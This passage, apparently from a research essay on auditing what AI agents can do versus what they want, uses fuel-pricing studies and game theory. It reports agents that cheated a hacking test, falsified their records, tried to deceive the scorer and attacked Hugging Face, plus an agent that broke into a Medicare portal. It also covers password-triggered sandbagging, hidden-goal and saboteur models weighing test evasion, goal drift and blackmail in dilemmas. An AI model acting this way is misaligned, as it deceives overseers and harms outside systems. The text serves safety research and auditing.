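The comparison can show which model fits better but not how the coordination came about, and its result depends on modelling demand correctly. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms. Doane, Froeb and colleagues are sceptical that the effect is large. They put the best published estimate at roughly 1.5% of rent and point out that the main legal cases ended in settlements, without a court finding that anyone broke competition law. Their figure is compatible with the $25 estimate, since $25 is 1.5% of a monthly rent of about $1,670.

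### Do faster reactions give sellers more power?

As with the language models that set prices, the answer depends on whether the auditor looks at one moment or a sequence of prices. Pricing software does not change which prices a station can choose at any one moment. Over a day, though, a station that can react within minutes can keep its price matched to a slower competitor's most of the time, which a station that sets its price once each morning cannot do.

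The new powers do not include the power to keep prices high, which is the one an auditor would worry about. Let the harm set contain every outcome in which two competing stations both charge a high price all day. Neither station can force such an outcome alone, however fast its software, because the other can always cut its price. The two together could force one even without software. All three tests for harm therefore give the same results before and after the stations adopt the software.

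Speed can still change the slower station's incentives. Suppose 100 drivers arrive evenly over an hour and buy from the cheaper of two stations, or split equally if the prices are the same. A station earns €5 per driver at the high price and €3 at the low price. The slower station can change its price only at the start of the hour. The faster station starts with the high price, and its software matches any cut 15 minutes later.

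| Slow station's choice | Its profit for the hour |
|---|---|
| high price | 50 × €5 = €250 |
| low price, if the fast station did not react | 100 × €3 = €300 |
| low price, with a match after 15 minutes | (25 + 37.5) × €3 = €187.50 |

The slow station therefore keeps its price high, although nothing prevents it from cutting. A cut would pay only if the fast station took more than 40 minutes to match it.

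The example also requires the fast station to stick to its plan, even though it could earn €300 in the first hour by undercutting the slow station. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyse a more general model in which a firm reacts faster than its competitor and also commits to its pricing rule for some time, as firms do when they rarely update their software. Such a firm can raise prices substantially by itself, even if its competitor cares only about immediate profit. Consumers can end up worse off than if the two firms had colluded.

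Brown and MacKay call this coercion, but the competitor could still charge a low price and chooses not to because it cares about profit. An effectivity function for the whole sequence of prices would show that the fast firm can punish a price cut. The auditor would also need to know what the competitor wants in order to conclude that the threat keeps prices high.

### Higher margins after sellers lost powers

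Fuel prices in Australia rose after one retailer lost fast access to its competitors' prices, the opposite of what we might expect if speed helps sellers keep prices high. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies five large fuel retailers that shared the prices of all their stations through a private platform every 15 or 30 minutes. The competition authority took them to court, and one retailer left the platform under the settlement. It could no longer follow its competitors' prices closely, but they could still follow its prices because the platform's operator began collecting them by hand.

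According to the 2023 draft by Byrne and colleagues, the margin of the retailer that left rose by 5.9 Australian cents a litre and those of the other four by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50%. They argue that a retailer that cannot react quickly is in effect committed to its price, so it can gain by setting a higher one, because competitors who see it will raise theirs too. The retailer's daily profit rose by 4%, while its competitors' profits rose by 38% to 77%.

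Since 1 April 2026, all fuel stations in Germany may raise prices only at noon but may cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after. Petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while diesel margins did not change significantly. One possible reason is that more predictable prices make it easier for competitors, without any agreement, to avoid undercutting one another.

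This evidence is weaker than the Australian evidence because the rule applied to every station, which left no comparison group, and because the war in Iran had been disturbing fuel prices for a month. The effect was also strongest right after the change and then faded, so it may not last.

The fuel studies don't give an auditor a simple rule for predicting prices from sellers' powers. Margins rose in Germany when competing stations all gained speed, in Australia when one retailer lost speed, and apparently again in Germany when every station lost the power to raise prices more than once a day.

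The noon rule also shows that written rules can be a poor guide to what agents are able to do. By May 2026, 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken it, according to an analysis of official price data reported in DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026). An auditor who had copied the legal rule into the effectivity function would have left out an action that almost a fifth of the stations took.

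### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The same gap between intended and actual powers was central to an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

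OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. To pass a task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string, known as a flag. Each agent worked in an isolated environment, but all could install software packages from a shared repository, which was not designed to stop users from communicating. Agents found that they could leave messages for one another there using only the permissions needed to install packages.

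Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that unintended faults in the test had made impossible. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, the agents had developed a universal cheat that let them work out the flag for any task.

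The agents did not think this would be enough, because they believed the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Groups of agents therefore tried to find out how the scoring worked and how to deceive it. Some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. The attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents, grew out of this effort. Its main purpose seems to have been to learn about the scoring program.

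As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so the flags alone would have been enough to pass. An analyst who knew the real rules and assumed that the agents wanted to pass would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. Their actual behavior depended on a false belief about the rules.

The agents also did not act only for themselves. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done better to let another take the risk. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The agents reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

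The result of a power audit done beforehand would have depended on which actions the auditor listed. An auditor working from the intended design would probably have left out messages between agents and actions against another company, and the audit would then have shown that no coalition could carry out the attack. With a complete list of actions, it would have flagged at least the group of 700.

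Adding the message board to that complete list might not have changed the result, because the board helped agents find and carry out joint plans, and the effectivity function is calculated as if they could already do so. Isolated agents might have been unable to choose the right actions until they could pool what they knew, like the two robots that each saw only one card.

Even a complete audit could not have shown how many agents would take part. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 6% of the agents used the board, although the others presumably had similar access to the repository. Many of the participants differed from the other agents in that their task was impossible, which is a fact about their situation rather than their permissions. The faulty tests in Vaid's experiments gave agents a similar reason to cheat.

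### The Medicare portal

A second incident required no coordination between agents. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. The agent was working on a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

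An auditor who relied on the portal's division between public and non-public files would have concluded that the agent could reach only the public ones. If the auditor had tested the portal and found the weakness, the force test would have flagged a single agent. No one organisation was in a good position to do the whole audit, because OpenAI knew what tools its agent had, while the Australian government was responsible for the portal. A complete list of powers for agents that can use the internet would have to include the weaknesses of every system they can connect to.

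Better information about the agent's goals might not have helped either. An auditor who knew only its harmless purpose, health research, would have had little reason to expect a break-in.

### What incident reports leave out

Incidents become public only if somebody notices and discloses them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face case to realise that its own models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Breaches that cause less trouble for outsiders may never become public, so the published cases cannot show how often agents misuse their access.

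They also lack a comparison group. Assad and colleagues could compare stations that adopted the software with stations that did not, and each station with its own past. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the message board at some point. It therefore cannot show how many others found the board but did not use it, or whether agents with solvable tasks would have joined if they had found it.

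Reports also tend to describe the route the agents took, not every route open to them. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. An auditor could use such a report to confirm that certain powers existed, but not to construct the full effectivity function.

The evidence has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long records, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Some communication was missing from the data. About 7% of the records the team evaluated contained falsified passages, though all of those it saw were small. OpenAI chose the dates covered and could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

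## Auditing what agents can do or what they want

An operator who wants to prevent incidents like these can examine what the agents are able to do, what they want, or both. The argument for concentrating on what they can do has four premises:

1. An auditor cannot read an agent's goals off its behaviour.
2. Goals can change with a new prompt, further training or different teammates.
3. An agent may hide its goals.
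4. An auditor can inspect permissions and rules directly, and these stay the same when goals change.

If the premises hold, operators should rely more on limits on what agents can do than on findings about their goals. The defenders of power indices in the EU dispute argued similarly that a constitution should not depend on what its present members want.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. A *reward function* represents those goals by scoring each action in each situation, and a *policy* gives the action the agent takes in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many reward functions can fit the same policy, even if the agent always acts optimally. For example, a function that gives every action the same score fits any behaviour.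 Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives, but this is only a rule of thumb.

The ambiguity remains even if the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They resolve it for a special class of problems, in which the agent is also rewarded for keeping its choices partly random.

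In the database example, the unanimous vote for deletion is a Nash equilibrium under the voting rule for all 216 sets of rankings, so an auditor who observes that vote cannot rule out any of them, even by assuming that the agents are playing an equilibrium.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a pair that produces it. Their first theorem is:

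for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof takes one line. The planner p can be one that produces π for every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

Suppose agent 2 names deletion every time under the kingmaker rule. It may like deletion best and choose well, like deletion least and always choose the worst option, or name deletion regardless of what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring the simplest explanation does not settle which of these is right. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, crude explanations like these three are among the simplest available, and any sensible account of an agent has an alternative of similar length with exactly the opposite goals. These results are less rigorous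 than the theorem because they assume a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define.

If an agent is known to act optimally, an observer can resolve the ambiguity that matters about its goals by watching it in enough different environments. This may not work if the agent's rationality is unknown. The observer must then make assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to its goals, and cannot derive those assumptions from the observations.

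This supports the first premise, but is a weaker objection to goal-based audits than it might seem. An auditor who knew an agent's complete policy could predict whether it would delete the database without knowing why, but auditors see only a sample of situations and need some idea of the agent's goals to predict what it will do in the rest. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, give an example from a model they had trained to sabotage its developer, Anthropic. When someone pressed the model to release another AI system without authorisation, it refused, as an honest model would have. In its written reasoning, it considered that this might be a test, and that refusing might win it more freedom for sabotage later.

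The theorem also covers only behaviour, whereas an auditor of an AI model may have access to its training data, written reasoning and internal computations.

### Audits of models with hidden goals

Researchers measure how much this extra material helps by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted problem. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known faults in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the aim. The fourth could only query the model, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data.

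A game like this is hard to repeat because the auditors learn the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a report from Anthropic, describes an AI auditor that can attempt the same game many times. The auditor tended to fixate on its early guesses and did better when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess it. An AI auditor investigates each model, then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. This is a generous standard, since an auditor in practice would not know which of the ten to believe.

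In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), two of five models hid abilities instead of goals. They sandbagged, meaning they did worse on a test than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead the auditors. Treutlein and colleagues also used five models, three of them saboteurs, but did not train the saboteurs to hide.

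| Study | Auditor and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | human team, queries only | failed |
| Marks and colleagues | three human teams with more access | all succeeded |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | AI auditor with chat, training data and model internals | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooled runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI auditor, chat only | 35.5% |
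| Sheshadri and colleagues | chat, plus a tool that has the model continue many generated texts | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | human team with transcripts, prompts and internals | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | the same team, also allowed to train the models | 2 of 5 |
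| Treutlein and colleagues | AI auditor alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs found |
| Treutlein and colleagues | AI auditor and a human reviewer | all 5 models classified correctly |

More access does not reliably improve results. The honesty tool made Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor worse, because it often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Yet *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better tool of the same type, which raised the discovery rate from about 43% to between 83% and 91% on some of the same models. Goyal and colleagues found that small neural networks trained to detect lies in four language models gained most of the benefit from one internal layer, and that further access did not always help them detect unfamiliar kinds of lies.

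How a model acquired its behaviour affects auditing success as much as the tools do. Averaged over the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and in 22.2% on the hardest. Results for the improved honesty tool cover only models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which are generally easier to audit than models that learned from examples. Nobody knows which group a future model with goals of its own would resemble.

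The saboteurs' case shows that an audit can fail even when the evidence is there. The AI auditor almost always noted the sabotage when it summarized single conversations, but it dropped this finding when it condensed about 2,100 conversations into an overall report. The human reviewer found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

All these audits examine one model at a time. If an auditor had an independent 58% chance of identifying the goals of each of three database agents, the chance of identifying all three agents' goals would be 0.58³, or about 20%.

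The premise about hiding therefore holds in part. Auditors can find some hidden goals, especially with good tools and full access, but failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Catching problems by reading what models write may also be getting harder. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

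### Goals that drift during a task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents saw news stories and messages from staff and investors in favour of the other goal, but were never ordered to change. The drift score compares an agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, scores 0.2.

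All four models drifted to some extent. With a simple instruction to maximise profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift substantially, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of words).

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), every model except the oldest, GPT-4o mini, showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in its direction. Only GPT-5.1 stayed on course in all the trading experiments.

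Agents in a shared deployment often pick up work that another agent has begun. An auditor who tested each model from a fresh start would have missed this weakness, just as an auditor who tested each of Vaid's coding agents by itself would have missed much of the cheating that spread between them.

Menon and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the instruction to maximise profit was replaced with one to minimise emissions. An operator therefore cannot assume that rewriting a prompt changes the agent's goal.

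Drift scores measure behaviour, so they are as hard to interpret as behaviour is. Some of the models that drifted correctly stated their goal and bought the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones. Their goal may have changed (a change in the reward function), or they may have pursued the right goal badly (a fault in the planner). Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot distinguish the two.

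An agent that drifts from its instructions does not always become more dangerous. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule to follow over twelve tasks and placed comments opposing it in the code. GPT-5 mini was told to save time by skipping a security check, and by the ninth task it broke this rule in every run. The agents were much less likely to drop a rule that favoured security. But Grok Code Fast 1, which was told to protect privacy, sometimes exported users' records without anonymising them after reading comments in favour of complete data.

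Anyone who can edit the comments could exploit this, for example by inventing a security problem. A power audit can list who may edit them, but it would not count these people as able to force what the coding agent does, because the agent can ignore the comments.

### Good behaviour in new situations

The second premise would be less worrying if training could give agents good goals that held up in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI model can serve its own ends by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases.

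The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data reduced it to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. It also improved results on a separate assessment of misbehaviour, although these conversations look quite unlike the test.

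Some training does carry over to other situations, but an auditor cannot tell from a good test score whether it has. Training on dilemmas that resemble the test can improve the score without changing behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. An auditor who relies on a test of tendencies should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on anything similar.

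Knowing the last stage of training is not enough to tell what values a model has either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same final training and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

### Are permissions easier to inspect?

The fourth premise also needs qualifying, because agents' actual powers can differ from their intended ones, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models could reach the internet because of a mistake in the setup of another organisation's test environment.

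This type of error is easy to check for. Trying to open a web page from inside the environment would have revealed the connection, whereas no comparable test exists for goals. But a correct list would not have been enough to predict the outcome. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised. Anthropic blames the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

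### The case against power audits

One objection to power audits is that they flag every system, so operators learn little from the alarms. Every system is flagged because all its agents together can force any possible harm. Much smaller groups of useful agents will often trigger alarms too, because the write access needed to repair a database usually also allows an agent to damage it.

However, the alarms differ in how many agents it takes to cause the harm. Deleting the database might take one agent in one system and three in another, and an operator can compare designs by the size of the smallest dangerous group. This helps less if the agents are copies of one model, because they may all go wrong together. Goal-based audits also produce false alarms. In their first attempt, Taylor and colleagues' auditors flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbaggers.

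Another objection is that an agent's powers depend on its skill as well as its permissions. An agent can break into a government portal only if it is good enough at hacking, so the auditor has to measure that skill, and the agent may do worse in the test than it could. The auditor could instead assume that every agent can do whatever its permissions and the software's weaknesses allow, but that would produce even more alarms.

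Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models had been sandbagging. That matters less in a power audit, because the auditor wants to know what a model can do, not whether it held back.

The method requires a correct solution to the task being audited, because examples from other tasks did not work. Such a solution may not exist for the most advanced attacks. A model that underperforms because of its own goals may also be harder to unlock than one that responds to a password.

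The remaining objection is that limits on power make agents less useful. Suppose the database sometimes needs to be deleted, and each of the three agents is out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others. If any two agents can delete it, necessary deletions happen 99.3% of the time. If all three must agree, this falls to 85.7%. But requiring all three also protects against hostile agents. If each has an independent 1% chance of wanting an improper deletion, the chance that enough of them want it falls from about 3 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Whether the stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how harmful an improper deletion would be compared with failing to make a necessary one.

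The operator can sometimes avoid this tradeoff by making the action less harmful. If the operator keeps a backup that the agents cannot reach, deleting the database is only an inconvenience, so any two agents can keep the power to delete it.

### What frameworks and laws ask for

AI developers already use both types of audit. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do as models become more dangerous, and Taylor and colleagues note that developers commonly use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide when to take extra precautions. These tests measure what a model can do, whatever its goals. Anthropic also looks for harmful tendencies before it releases a model, and has cited these audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company.

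*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two concrete types of argument that a misaligned model poses little risk. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm if it tried, and a control argument is that safeguards would stop it. Both are claims about power, and neither requires the auditor to know the model's goals.

A capability threshold for a single model can miss what a group can do, as in Pauly's example of two agents who can force t only by acting together. A model may also pass when tested alone and fail when it takes over another agent's work. To cover groups, a framework would have to require tests of the whole deployment, including the channels through which agents can pass messages and files.

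Legal reporting requirements can miss group incidents for other reasons. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, because the agents were taking a test and nobody died or was injured. As described, the definition does not depend on how many agents were involved.

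The law therefore did not oblige OpenAI to report the attack. METR's investigation, the only one by outsiders, covered seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could study what the agents had done but not test what that model would do under slightly different conditions. Goyal and colleagues see recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as part of a move towards compulsory audits, and argue that auditors' access, data and computing power should fit the audit's purpose.

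### Three audits of the database

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 have the rankings acb, cab and bac, and three auditors do not know this. The first auditor sees only the table of powers, the second also has the full rules, and the third can also watch the agents work on a copy of the database. In these trials, each agent votes for its favourite outcome under the voting rule. Under the kingmaker rule, agents 2 and 3 name their favourites and agent 1 picks agent 2.

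The table of powers is enough to show that deletion is an equilibrium outcome for 56 of the 216 sets of rankings, whatever the rule. In each of these sets, at least two agents like deletion best, and two agents can force it together. Neither then has a reason to change its strategy, and the third agent cannot change the result.

The trials narrow down the agents' rankings if the auditor assumes that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. Under the voting rule, agent 1 could have brought about any outcome, so it must like repair best. Agent 2 could have changed the outcome to leaving the database alone, and agent 3 could have changed it to deletion, so each must prefer repair to that alternative. This leaves 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible sets of rankings. Under the kingmaker rule, agent 2 must like deletion best, and agent 1 must prefer it to leaving the database alone. Agent 3 could not have changed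 the result, so the auditor learns nothing about its ranking, which leaves 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 sets.

| Question | Powers only | Powers and full rules | Powers, full rules and observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups can delete the database? | any two agents, or all three | the same | the same |
| Can the auditor tell the two rules apart? | no | yes | yes |
| For how many sets of rankings is deletion a Nash equilibrium outcome? | at least 56 | voting rule 216, kingmaker rule 120 | the same |
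| Does one plan keep the database safe whichever single agent misbehaves? | unknown | voting rule yes, kingmaker rule no | the same, and whether the agents follow such a plan in trials |
| How many sets of rankings remain possible? | 216 | 216 | voting rule 18, kingmaker rule 36, assuming equilibrium |
| What did the agents do in trials? | unknown | unknown | voting rule: repair; kingmaker rule: deletion |
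| What could make the findings out of date? | a change in what some group can force | any change in the rules, including who can read what | also a new prompt, model or teammate |
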